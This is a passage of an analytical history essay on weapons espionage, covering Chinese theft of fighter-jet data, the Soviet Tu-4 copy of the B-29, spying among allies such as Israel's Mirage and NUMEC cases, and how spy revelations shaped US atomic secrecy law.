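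Much of this information was unclassified. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told a Senate hearing in June 2013 that he was confident about the F-35's classified data but "not at all confident" about the unclassified data. Breaking Defense (2013) quotes him as saying that such thefts reduced rivals' costs and lead time. East Idaho News' *Defense Official Calls F-35 Plans Compromised by Cyber-Theft a 'Major Problem'* (2013) reports that he promised stronger consequences for contractors who protected data badly. Officials had left some of the information unclassified because they thought it less important, but a thief who collects thousands of such files may learn things that no single file contains.

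Small suppliers are easy targets because they hold valuable data but have few security staff. In July 2016, a hacker breached an Australian engineering firm with 50 employees and took about 30 gigabytes of data, including some on the F-35. The national cybersecurity agency did not learn of the breach until November. First 5000's *Adelaide defence firm hacked for F35 data* reports that the firm was four levels below the main defense contractors and had not updated its software for a year. The responsible minister said the data was commercial, not classified, and that he did not know who had taken it (ARN's *Aussie contractor hack saw Joint Strike Fighter plans stolen*). The case is therefore good evidence of a weak supply chain but not of Chinese espionage.

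Su's accomplices also broke into Boeing's internal network, though they found it harder to penetrate than they had expected. OODA Loop, quoting a book by the journalist Jim Sciutto, says no one discovered them for three years. Insiders also took documents. Yu Long, a Chinese citizen living in the United States, admitted taking military program documents from United Technologies, which then owned the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, and carrying them to China.

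### The case that copying has become harder

Gilli and Gilli argue that a country can gain from imitation only if the industry needed to use foreign designs is fairly easy to acquire and the know-how behind those designs spreads quickly. They think both conditions held around 1900 and neither holds now, because weapons have become much more complex.

By their account, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4, a 1958 fighter, ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. Every part can interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows much faster than the number of parts. Making everything work together, which engineers call systems integration, depends on years of testing, and no one person understands all of it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy who recruited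 one of them would get only a small part of the team's knowledge.

Small errors also matter more. A stealth aircraft can become visible to radar if three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch. In a jet engine, a difference of a tenth of a millimeter can matter. A thief may learn such tolerances from stolen documents and still have no way to achieve them. The Soviet Union learned how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, partly through John Walker's spy ring, but its own milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

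Gilli and Gilli compare China with imperial Germany. In 1906, Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship whose turbines and heavy guns made all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany had been building advanced warships for little more than a decade. The German navy had known of the idea since 1903 but kept designing older types, and the navy's leader, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed work on turbines. Even so, Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. Its steelmaker Krupp could turn to making naval armor, and its chemical industry could turn to making better propellant for shells. According to the figures Gilli and Gilli use, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

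China should have had an easier time because it had faster economic growth, foreign investment in its aircraft industry and far more stolen information. It also obtained at least part of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999. Yet the J-20 entered service only in 2017, about twenty years after work began, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22. They wrote that its sides and rear reflected too much radar, and Chinese media reported trouble with its flight control software.

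Engines were the clearest failure. China spent about $22 billion on developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and engineers had still not found the main cause in 2018. The Chinese engines in an older fighter, a copy of Russia's Su-27, at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian original.

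The comparison with Germany is imperfect because Germany was already a world leader in steel and chemicals, while China in the 1990s was building fighters from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. Germany may have caught up faster partly because it was less far behind, and not only because battleships were simpler. Its success is also weak evidence about espionage, since its navy made little use of the intelligence it received.

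Gilli and Gilli's estimate of how little China saved has problems too. They put the J-20's cost advantage at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million against $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent. The price of one aircraft is also a poor measure of how much research China avoided. They point out that both countries took about twenty years, but theft may still have saved China time, because it started much further behind and might have needed thirty years on its own.

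### The Soviet copy of the B-29

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews, and kept the aircraft. The B-29 was probably the most advanced bomber in the world, and in 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy it. Tupolev had the aircraft themselves to work from, which were better than blueprints.

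Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, used another for test flights and training, and kept the third intact for reference. They had to measure, draw and reproduce roughly 100,000 parts, which involved hundreds of factories and institutes. American aluminum sheet was sized in fractions of an inch, and Soviet mills did not produce those thicknesses. Using the next thickness up everywhere would have made the bomber too heavy, and the next one down could have made it too weak, so the engineers had to recalculate part by part. They used Soviet guns and engines instead of copying the American ones, though the engines came from a design bureau that had been building on licensed American technology since the 1930s.

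The copy, called the Tu-4, flew in May 1947, less than two years after the order, and the Soviet Union built more than 800. This was a remarkable success, but the industry that achieved it had just been producing tens of thousands of warplanes a year. Engineers could see from the aircraft itself what each part looked like and how it fitted with the others, but they still had to find out how to make the materials.

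| | German dreadnoughts | Tu-4 | J-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model | HMS Dreadnought (1906) | B-29 (1944) | F-22 (2005), in part |
| What the imitator had | Early reports, mostly ignored | Three complete aircraft | Stolen files, F-117 wreckage, foreign suppliers |
| Time taken | 3 to 5 years | Under 2 years to first flight | About 20 years to enter service |
| Result | About equal | Close copy | Different design, inferior to the F-22 in 2019 |

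The Tu-4 broadly supports Gilli and Gilli, since it is hard to imagine anyone copying an F-22 in two years, even with three of them to take apart. But the B-29 it copied was extremely complex for its time, which suggests that complexity alone did not prevent copying. The Soviet aircraft industry was close enough to the American one to understand the B-29s it had. The copy was also soon outdated. By 1951, Soviet jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea, which showed that the Soviet Union's own large fleet of Tu-4s was vulnerable.

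### Chinese fighters since 2019

Some of Gilli and Gilli's evidence is now out of date. They noted that three of the four J-20s at China's main air show in November 2018 had Russian engines, and inferred that the Chinese engines were unreliable. By 2023, according to The Aviationist, the Chinese WS-10 had replaced the Russian engine. The WS-10 was a stopgap until the more powerful WS-15, then in flight testing, was ready.

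China had probably built around 300 J-20s by 2025, while the United States had built fewer than 200 F-22s. At the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China flew improved versions of the J-20, including a two-seater, and the J-35A, a smaller stealth fighter first shown publicly in November 2024. Later in September 2025, state media released video of a naval J-35 taking off by catapult from China's newest aircraft carrier, the Fujian.

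The J-15, an older carrier fighter, has also improved. Gilli and Gilli reported that it could take off with no more than half its fuel or four missiles, and that China was looking for a replacement. The limit came partly from weak engines and partly from the ramps on China's first carriers. A newer J-15 with Chinese engines now uses the Fujian's catapults.

The best combat evidence comes from May 2025, when Pakistani pilots flying Chinese-built J-10 fighters shot down at least two Indian aircraft, according to American officials. At least one was a French-built Rafale. The J-10 is not a stealth aircraft, so the shootdowns don't show how a J-20 would do against an F-22. They do suggest that Chinese industry can make a fighter, radar and long-range missile work together, a kind of integration that Gilli and Gilli thought especially hard.

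This progress weakens their description of China in 2019 more than their theory. They argued that China could not catch up quickly or cheaply by copying, not that it would fail. China has had access to a great deal of foreign technology and has worked on modern fighter engines since the 1980s, yet it was still testing the WS-15 in 2023. Photographs from 2025 suggest that some newer J-20s may have the WS-15, but they cannot show how often the engine needs repair.

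Critics who told the two scholars that a determined government will find a way also look partly right. In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli replied that skills take a very long time to learn, however much a country wants them. China seems to have had both the will and the time. Its recent success is good evidence of what decades of spending and practice can do, so it is hard to judge from that success how much the stolen files contributed.

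### What the thefts could have saved

The strongest claim for the value of the thefts comes from James Lewis, a technology policy expert, who told a congressional commission that without espionage it would probably have taken China "years longer" to produce a stealth fighter (*Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014). He did not say how many years. Matt McInnis, an analyst quoted by The Aviationist, said that espionage and Russian help had together cut China's technological lag from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. His estimate does not separate the effect of espionage from that of Russian help, and Lewis names foreign investment, not spying, as China's largest source of technology.

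Stolen data on stealth or sensors could help China bring a usable fighter into service sooner, even with the engine years late. Unlike the Soviets waiting for plutonium, China could fly a weaker J-20 with a Russian or older Chinese engine while it developed the intended one.

Some of the files Su's group took recorded how Americans had solved problems. Of the 146 files and folders he highlighted in one list of C-17 material, at least 19 had "test" or "testing" in their names. Lewis argues that contractors' databases are valuable because they show design changes, production problems and test results. A large engineering company writes down a great deal of its experience, even though much of it is never recorded, as Gilli and Gilli say. A rival could use these records to decide what to test first and which designs to avoid, though many results would apply only to American parts.

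Stolen data can also help an air force fight an aircraft that its own industry cannot build. The F-35's heat maps might help designers of infrared sensors, and its radar details might help with jamming. This requires much less absorptive capacity than copying, since the thief needs to know how the aircraft behaves, not how to manufacture it. Lewis says that China could try to develop countermeasures from what it stole, and that the compromised systems included American missile defenses as well as fighters. No public evidence shows that stolen data has given China a countermeasure that works. The United States can reduce the damage by changing software and tactics, but it cannot easily change the shape of an aircraft already in service.

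## Espionage among allies

Friendly governments also steal weapons secrets from one another. In *Spying on Friends and Foes*, Dictus (2022) reviewed a Pentagon research center's records on 180 people involved in espionage against the United States between 1975 and 2008. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, was the intended recipient in at least 73 cases and China in 18, but Israel and the Philippines were each the recipient in five, Taiwan in two, and Japan, France, Italy and Greece in one each. Dictus thinks the records undercount allies, because both governments have reason to keep it quiet when one ally catches another spying.

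### Why friendly states spy

Allies steal what they think they need and the United States won't give them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Allies Steal Secrets*. For weapons, this is often technology they can copy. *Economic Espionage* (1996), GAO's testimony to the Senate, describes one unnamed American ally that spied to build up its defense industry and another that wanted to become self-sufficient in arms. GAO noted that copying also spares an ally the cost of research and gives it better weapons to export. In 1992, GAO told Congress that espionage had saved the Soviet Union, France and Israel billions of dollars and many years of research.

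It is often hard to tell a government's spying from a company's. Ronald Hoffman, a manager at an American defense contractor, sold software that identified rockets by their exhaust trails to four Japanese companies, including Nissan and Mitsubishi. He made $750,000 before his secretary noticed a suspicious fax. Dictus treats this as espionage by an ally, but the buyers were private companies, so the case is weak evidence of spying by the Japanese government.

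Other spying aims to find out what an ally knows or plans. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, gave Israel satellite photographs and information about Soviet weapons and Arab countries because he thought the United States was wrongly withholding them. In *Why We Must Spy on Our Allies* (The National Interest, 2013), Elbridge Colby, a former US intelligence official, argued that Americans had good reason to watch their allies because they had promised to defend them with their lives. One of his examples was Germany, which had seriously considered building nuclear weapons after the Second World War. His argument is a good reason to monitor an ally or stop it from getting the bomb, but a much weaker reason to steal its designs.

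### The Mirage drawings

Israel had bought 50 Mirage 5 fighters from France, but a French arms embargo blocked their delivery after the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Israel's air force already depended on French Mirages, so it also needed a new source of engines and spare parts.

Israel found a source in Switzerland, Alfred Frauenknecht, an engineer at Sulzer, which made the Mirage's Atar engine for the Swiss Air Force under a French license. His duties included destroying plans after the company had microfilmed them. According to JTA's *Israelis Have No Comment on Report*, Swiss officials said that he burned waste paper instead and hid the original plans in crates. From the fall of 1968, the crates crossed the Rhine by barge to Israeli agents in West Germany.

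The haul came to about 200,000 documents, weighing more than two tons (NZPA-Reuter's *Mirage Plans*). It included models and tooling instructions, which supply some of the information missing from drawings. Frauenknecht admitted taking money but said he had felt morally obliged to help Israel. The judges decided that he had not been driven by greed but had still been interested in becoming rich. JTA's *Frauenknecht Gets 4 1/2 Years at Hard Labor* puts his payment at 860,000 Swiss francs, or about $200,000. NZPA-Reuter gave roughly a tenth of that, which looks like a misplaced digit, since the Swiss attorney general had also said $200,000.

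Israel went on to build the Nesher, which was close to a Mirage 5, and then the Kfir, developed from the same airframe. Sulzer made engines, and reports from the trial mostly describe engine plans, so Israel probably needed help beyond Frauenknecht's with the rest of the aircraft. The online database LittleSis credits him with the full plans for the Mirage 5, which seems to overstate what he supplied.

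Israel had flown and maintained an earlier Mirage since 1962, and its aircraft industry had built a French jet trainer under license. The French manufacturer, Dassault, had developed the Mirage 5 in response to Israeli requirements. Some histories claim that Dassault secretly kept helping after the embargo, or even that Israel received French-made aircraft in crates. If either claim is true, the spy deserves much less credit for the Nesher. Even if neither is, Israel started from a better position than the Soviet engineers who copied the B-29, because it had both the aircraft and manufacturing documents for the engine.

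The drawings were most useful for keeping the existing Mirages flying and for powering the Nesher. The Kfir used an American engine, so Israel reduced its dependence on France partly by depending more on the United States.

### The krytron shipments

In the early 1980s, Richard Kelly Smyth, an engineer in Orange County, California, shipped about 800 krytrons to Israel without the required State Department approval. Krytrons are small electronic switches used in devices ranging from photocopiers to nuclear weapon triggers. The buyer was Heli Trading, then owned by Arnon Milchan, an Israeli arms trader who later became a Hollywood producer.

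A grand jury indicted Smyth in 1985, but he fled and spent 16 years in Spain. After his extradition, he pleaded guilty to exporting 50 krytrons in 1982 and to making a false statement (UPI's *U.S. man admits nuke-linked sale to Israel* (2001)). He received 40 months in prison and a $20,000 fine. The judge let him apply for parole at once (the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Sentenced in Nuclear Trigger Case*).

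Israel said that the krytrons were not for nuclear weapons, and it returned most of them after the indictment. This suggests that Israel had not used the ones it returned, but does not show what happened to the rest. MERIP's *Exporting Nuclear Triggers* (1987) reports that Smyth had also planned to send Israel a compound used in solid rocket fuel, through companies that Milchan owned. The source was an anonymous executive who said he had read a document upside down, so this is weak evidence of a wider weapons scheme. Smyth's plea shows that he broke export law, but not what the krytrons were for.

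### The uranium missing from Pennsylvania

A more serious suspicion concerns fissile material. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed highly enriched uranium for the US government in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission investigated the plant's stocks in 1965 and found that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 had gone missing since 1957, of which it could not explain 93.8 kilograms.

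Roger Mattson, a former Nuclear Regulatory Commission official, has published the main declassified records. In *The NUMEC Affair*, he calls the evidence that some of the uranium went to Israel "strong but not incontrovertible."

| Evidence that uranium went to Israel | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| The CIA reportedly found traces near Israel's Dimona nuclear complex of a grade of uranium made only in Portsmouth, Ohio | The CIA has not released the analysis, and the public accounts are secondhand |
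| NUMEC lost a larger share of its uranium than similar companies did | The official who had overseen checks on its accounts blamed sloppy operations |
| NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had frequent contact with Israeli officials, some of them in intelligence | He denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged him |
| Four Israelis with intelligence ties visited the plant in September 1968 | The government had discovered the shortage about three years earlier |
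| A former employee said he saw uranium canisters loaded for shipment to Israel in 1965 | He made the statement in 1980, when he had a dispute with the plant's new owner |

The uranium traces from Dimona are the most important evidence. They were reportedly 97.7 percent uranium-235, a grade used only in American naval fuel, which NUMEC processed. The highly enriched uranium that the United States had legally sent Israel for a research reactor was 93 percent uranium-235. If the reported figure is right, the legal shipments cannot be the source of the traces, but this does not prove that the uranium left through Apollo.

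Carelessness also doesn't rule out theft. Charles Keller, the official who blamed sloppy operations, added that someone planning to steal nuclear material would use "exactly this kind of operation." Many kilograms could have gone down drains or into waste while a smaller amount went to Israel. When the plant's next owner dismantled it, workers recovered 95 kilograms and estimated that another 31 remained in the walls and floors. The regulators expected about 337 kilograms to stay missing.

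Despite their number, the official investigations left much unsettled. When FBI agents interviewed Shapiro in 1966, they did not ask about the missing uranium. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, write that the Atomic Energy Commission had talked the FBI out of a criminal investigation because the commission feared publicity about its weak controls. The FBI was first ordered to investigate the disappearance itself in 1976. Two years later, Congress's auditors could not say whether a diversion had occurred, partly because the CIA and FBI had repeatedly refused them documents (Federation of American Scientists, *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, 2010).

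John Marcum, a White House official, wrote in 1977 that the CIA's case was "persuasive, though not conclusive." That still seems right. A diversion is likely if the reports about Dimona are accurate, and the government could help settle the question by releasing the analysis. A diversion would be an unusual kind of theft, since Israel would have gained the fuel instead of learning how to make it.

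### The CIA's source in Taiwan

The United States spied on Taiwan, a friendly government, to stop its nuclear weapons program. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had started the program in 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test. In 1974, the CIA concluded that Taiwan was pursuing its program with a weapon in mind and could make one in about five years (Taipei Times, 1999).

The United States first tried pressuring Taiwan. In September 1976, Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised not to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, but the work continued. Declassified documents in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) show that even an ally dependent on the United States resisted its demands and left it uncertain about the nuclear program.

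Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research center at a Taiwanese military institute, was a CIA informant who could answer some questions that diplomats could not. By January 1988, his information was so specific that American officials feared Taiwan would identify him. The CIA arranged a new passport and a work visa through an American company, and he flew to Seattle by way of Hong Kong (Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*).

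By March, Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant that could have extracted plutonium and had shut down a large reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency used Chang's testimony to have the institute's weapons facilities dismantled. Taiwan denied that it had planned to make nuclear weapons. It seems not to have decided to build a weapon, but to have wanted the ability to build one within months, before China or the United States could intervene.

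Chang's information probably mattered because it kept Taiwan from giving a general promise and carrying on in secret. But the United States also needed influence over Taiwan, which it had because Taiwan relied on American protection against China. A spy inside a more independent country's program might have provided equally good information without affecting the program. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, died the same month Chang left, so his successor faced the American demands while still establishing himself.

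The Americans needed only to know what Taiwan was building and where, not how to copy it.

Critics in Taiwan say that Chang betrayed the island and left it weaker against a Chinese invasion. He told CNN that he had acted for the good of Taiwan's people (NDTV's *Chang Hsein-yi Almost Made Taiwan a Nuclear Power*). He also said he worried about ambitious politicians, whatever their party (Taipei Times (2017)). He gave both explanations long after the event. Nobody can know whether he made Taiwan safer, because that depends on how China would have reacted to a Taiwanese bomb.

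### Open doors and limited punishments

People working for a friendly state often have a legitimate reason to be near secrets. Frauenknecht's employer had given him the plans so that he could destroy them. Four Israelis visited NUMEC in 1968 with the Atomic Energy Commission's approval, given by telephone. A security official asked only afterward whom they had met and what they had discussed. One of the visitors, Rafi Eitan, later ran Pollard as a spy. Khan's years in the Dutch centrifuge industry and the Soviet Union's wartime alliance with the United States had also made access easier.

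Courts have sometimes been lenient with people who spied for allies. Ben-Ami Kadish, a former employee of a US Army engineering center, gave an Israeli agent 50 to 100 classified documents between 1979 and 1985, including information about nuclear weapons and fighter jets. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an unregistered foreign agent, and the judge fined him $50,000, according to the Department of Justice. The sentence may reflect his age, about 85, as well as the country he helped. Jonathan Pollard, who also spied for Israel, received a life sentence and spent 30 years in prison.

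Governments find it harder to punish a friendly state than its spy. Switzerland expelled Israel's military attaché over the Mirage plans (JTA's *Swiss Oust Israeli Aide for Connection with Alleged Theft of Mirage Plans*). Ian Bond of the Center for European Reform told the Carnegie Endowment (2014) that even the Pollard case had only a limited effect on wider relations. During the NUMEC inquiries in 1977, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to keep attention away from the CIA's information, particularly because the secretary of state was about to visit the Middle East.

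In June 2026, American media reported that the Pentagon had raised its rating of the Israeli espionage threat to "critical," the highest level. The reported targets included Colby, by then the Pentagon's top policy official (Space War's *Pentagon raises threat of Israeli spying to 'critical'*). Both governments denied the reports. Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, a German intelligence expert, told DW that he believed the leak was deliberate (*Is Israel spying on US?*, 2026). In his view, President Trump wanted to pressure Israel over the wars in Iran and Lebanon but could not risk cutting military aid before the midterm elections.

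## How spy revelations changed secrecy law and allied cooperation

Israel has seldom lost much American cooperation because of its spying. Britain's government stole nothing from the Manhattan Project, yet in August 1946 a new American law cut Britain off from nearly all classified atomic research. Six months earlier, the public had learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada whose sources included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, his actions led the United States to end the exchange. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but other causes look at least as important.

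### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, Congress had to decide who would run atomic energy and how much of it would stay secret. The Army backed a bill that would have let a new commission set secrecy rules, much as the Army and Navy set their own. Many atomic scientists were tired of military control and lobbied against the bill, and its support collapsed. In December 1945, Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, proposed a more open, civilian-run alternative. It allowed basic science to circulate freely and relied on the Espionage Act of 1917 to protect technical secrets.

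In February 1946, General Groves leaked the story of Igor Gouzenko, the Soviet cipher clerk who had defected in Ottawa the previous September. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *Liminal 1946* that the Canadian ring did not worry Groves much, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important. But the news badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. In April, McMahon's committee rewrote the bill. It changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created a new legal category, Restricted Data.

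The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Restricted Data is called "born classified" because, unlike most American secrets, it is secret without an official having to classify it. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, points out that a private citizen could have an original idea about atomic energy and then break the law by telling someone.

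The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a maximum of 20 years in prison for passing on Restricted Data to help a foreign country. Someone who meant to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death, but only if the jury recommended it. The older Espionage Act, under which the government tried the Rosenbergs, was harsher in one respect, because it let a judge impose death without a jury's recommendation. In June 1953, lawyers argued that the 1946 Act should have governed the Rosenbergs' sentence. The Supreme Court rejected the argument on the day of the executions. Congress removed the death penalty from the atomic energy law in 1969.

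### How much the spy scare mattered

Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, studied the origins of Restricted Data for the U.S. Congress in 1980. He found that the senators on McMahon's committee had from the start cared more about guarding "the secret" than about scientific freedom, and that the spy news reinforced this priority.

They also had practical reasons for a new law. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, told them that the Espionage Act did not clearly cover secrets passed on in conversation or private letters unless prosecutors could prove subversive intent. It also did not cover discoveries by private people. The committee also gave up trying to separate basic science from technical information. The House of Representatives went further and required the FBI to investigate everyone with access to Restricted Data. A motion there to send the bill back to committee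 failed by only nine votes.

Wellerstein gives the scare more weight, writing that it caused McMahon and others to "change their tune a bit." He adds that the scientists' movement had lost momentum by April and that most scientists would accept any bill that kept the military from running everything.

Without the Gouzenko spy scare, Congress would almost certainly still have kept bomb designs secret, since even the Army's bill did that. The scare more plausibly affected how far the law went. Without it, McMahon might have settled for something like the Army's approach, in which officials decided case by case what to classify.

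The spy scare is a weaker explanation for the end of sharing with Britain. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were in place. Very few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime deal on atomic collaboration with Britain. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, reportedly said later that he would have written the law differently if he had known how much Britain had contributed. President Truman, who did know about the agreement, had already refused in April 1946 to help Britain build its own plants.

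The Canadian case also turned the public against Britain less than one might expect. Molinaro (2017), in *How the Cold War Began ... with British Help*, argues that British officials helped manage the response to Gouzenko, and that the resulting spectacle drew attention away from Nunn May, the British scientist at its center. Wartime secrecy probably did more than Nunn May to end the partnership, because it left legislators unaware that they were breaking a promise.

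The cutoff had one unplanned benefit. Klaus Fuchs was back in Britain and still spying, and he would have been well placed to pass on the new American research also if the exchange had continued.

### Fuchs and the talks with Britain

In January 1948, the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to exchange information in nine technical areas and to divide uranium ore, which the Americans badly needed. The exchange worked poorly, according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. British officials complained that it was slow and incomplete, and that it had never begun on some approved subjects. The director of the Argonne laboratory near Chicago refused to discuss anything classified with British visitors until someone clarified the rules.

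A broader round of talks opened in September 1949, as American officials were confirming the first Soviet test. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, thought the test had destroyed the case for relying on secrecy as a defense. The Americans offered to exchange all information and to give British and Canadian scientists places throughout their program. In return, they wanted Britain to limit itself to two production reactors and trade its plutonium for American bombs. Britain accepted much of this in late December but reserved the right to keep developing its own weapons.

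In mid-January 1950, two State Department officials thought the remaining differences over weapons were small enough to negotiate. The atomic energy commissioners were less impressed, and some worried that Britain had committed to full collaboration for only three years, or that it had said nothing about using the bombs in common war plans. Congress would also need to approve any long-term agreement, and several of its leading members had fiercely opposed the idea the previous summer.

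On 2 February, the commissioners learned that Fuchs had confessed. He held a senior post at Harwell, the British research center that the agreement would have tied to the American program. The next day, McMahon told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, "Apparently we are in a hell of a mess." The three governments suspended the talks.

Hewlett and Duncan conclude that the news about Fuchs ended hopes for a closely integrated program, but that its chances had been doubtful anyway. *What's the Context* (2020), by historians at the British Foreign Office, adds that the wider relationship survived, partly because Americans knew there had been spies on their own side too. The Fuchs case seems to have given opponents in Congress a good reason to reject an agreement that many of them already disliked.

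The failure probably made Britain more certain to build its own bomb. British negotiators had accepted that the American plan would postpone it. With no agreement to delay the work, Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952.

### Truman's hydrogen bomb directives

Fuchs signed his confession on 27 January 1950, and four days later Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. There is no good evidence that Fuchs's confession shaped his decision, and the commissioners heard about the confession only on 2 February. The Soviet test of the previous August is enough to explain the decision, since it had set off months of argument over how to respond.

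Truman's second directive, in March, ordered an all-out hydrogen bomb program. Hirsch and Mathews say the revelations about Fuchs's spying definitely influenced it. By then officials knew that Fuchs had attended the 1946 conference on Edward Teller's bomb design, and some military planners feared that the Soviet Union was already ahead.

Calculations at Los Alamos showed within months that the design Fuchs knew about did not work. Hans Bethe later said that his colleagues could have done those calculations sooner, because the data were already available. Richard Garwin said the same about measurements of how readily the fuel would burn. If Los Alamos had done this work in 1949, Truman would have known that he was ordering a crash program for a bomb nobody knew how to build. Instead, the government assumed that the design must be valuable because it had been stolen.

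Officials also tried to limit what Americans could read about the hydrogen bomb. In March 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article by Bethe on the weapon. According to Quist, the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

### How Britain regained access

The United States began relaxing its rules on sharing less than two years after Fuchs went to prison. The table shows how American law and agreements with Britain changed.

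| Year | Change | What the United States could share with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Atomic Energy Act | Almost nothing classified |
| 1948 | Informal agreement | Nine technical areas, excluding weapons |
| 1951 | Amendment to the 1946 Act | Some information on reactors and fissile material, if the president approved in writing |
| 1954 | New Atomic Energy Act | More civil information, and facts about weapons needed for joint military planning |
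| 1958 | Mutual Defence Agreement | Weapon designs and submarine reactor technology; nuclear materials from 1959 |
| 2024 | Amendment to the agreement | The same, with no expiry date |

The 1954 Act had more to do with business and diplomacy than with trust in British security. American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to offer other countries peaceful nuclear technology. The Act ended the government's monopoly on atomic energy but kept the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged.

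Britain regained access to American weapon designs after showing that it could build a hydrogen bomb without them. It tested one successfully in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union alarmed Americans by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The following year, Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, and only Britain qualified. By then Britain had useful results to offer in exchange, and the United States had less reason to withhold designs from a country that could make its own.

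In the early 1950s, partly under American pressure, Britain had also tightened its security by introducing "positive vetting," which meant actively investigating people in sensitive jobs instead of only checking existing files. Other spy scandals did not stop the two countries from restoring atomic cooperation. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who fled to Moscow in 1951, had served in Washington as a secretary of the committee that managed that cooperation. Britain did not need a spotless security record to regain access after twelve years.

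The positions had been reversed in 1941, when Britain thought it was ahead and showed no enthusiasm for President Roosevelt's proposal of a joint project, as Andrew Brown recounts. In both periods, the country that thought it was ahead saw little to gain from sharing.

### Security clearances and their costs

The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone who would have access to Restricted Data. A check like this would probably have kept David Greenglass out of Los Alamos, since he had belonged to the Young Communist League. It might also have stopped Theodore Hall, and it would very likely have excluded J. Robert Oppenheimer.

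When the 1954 Act opened atomic energy to private industry, security checks extended to the industry's workers. Relyea (1981), in *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*, notes that the checks reached a growing part of the economy with no direct connection to defense. An engineer who wanted to work on power stations might be turned down because of a relative's politics.

Oppenheimer became an influential government adviser after the war. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953 and held a hearing the following spring. Famous Trials' *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)* calls him the most prominent victim of the McCarthy era of anti-communist investigations. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners upheld the decision four to one.

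Groves had known about Oppenheimer's Communist connections when he cleared him in 1943, but Oppenheimer's resistance to the hydrogen bomb was new. Hirsch and Mathews report that one accusation against him was that he and Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, urged the government to delay the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952. Both had warned that the Soviets could learn from the test, and Oppenheimer was thinking of what they could learn from its fallout. The hearing therefore treated a proposal intended partly to protect a secret as evidence against him.

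The commission could have kept Oppenheimer away from secrets without a hearing, because his consulting contract was about to expire and officials could have stopped asking for his advice. In 2022, the government voided the decision to revoke his clearance because the process had been unfair.

The United States also forced out Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He applied for American citizenship in 1949, but in June 1950, a few months after the Fuchs case, the Army revoked his clearance because the FBI believed he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s. Qian denied it, and nobody has produced good evidence that he was a spy.

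When he then tried to leave for China, officials detained him. They ordered him deported but also barred him from leaving, because he knew too much. The United States released him in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China. He soon took charge of China's new missile research academy, and in 1966 China successfully tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

Qian had help building China's missiles from the Soviet Union, which supplied missiles and instruction until 1960. His American knowledge was at least five years old when he arrived, but he knew how to organize a large rocket program and train the people in it, which is the kind of tacit knowledge that spies find hardest to steal. Dan Kimball, the Navy's undersecretary in 1950, later called his removal the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. That may be too strong, but Qian probably helped China more than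 any documents he could have passed on would have.

### The 1999 reforms

The alleged theft of the W88 warhead design led Congress to reorganize the weapons laboratories. In June 1999, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" and recommended a semi-autonomous or independent agency to oversee nuclear weapons. Congress chose a semi-autonomous agency within the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which opened in March 2000.

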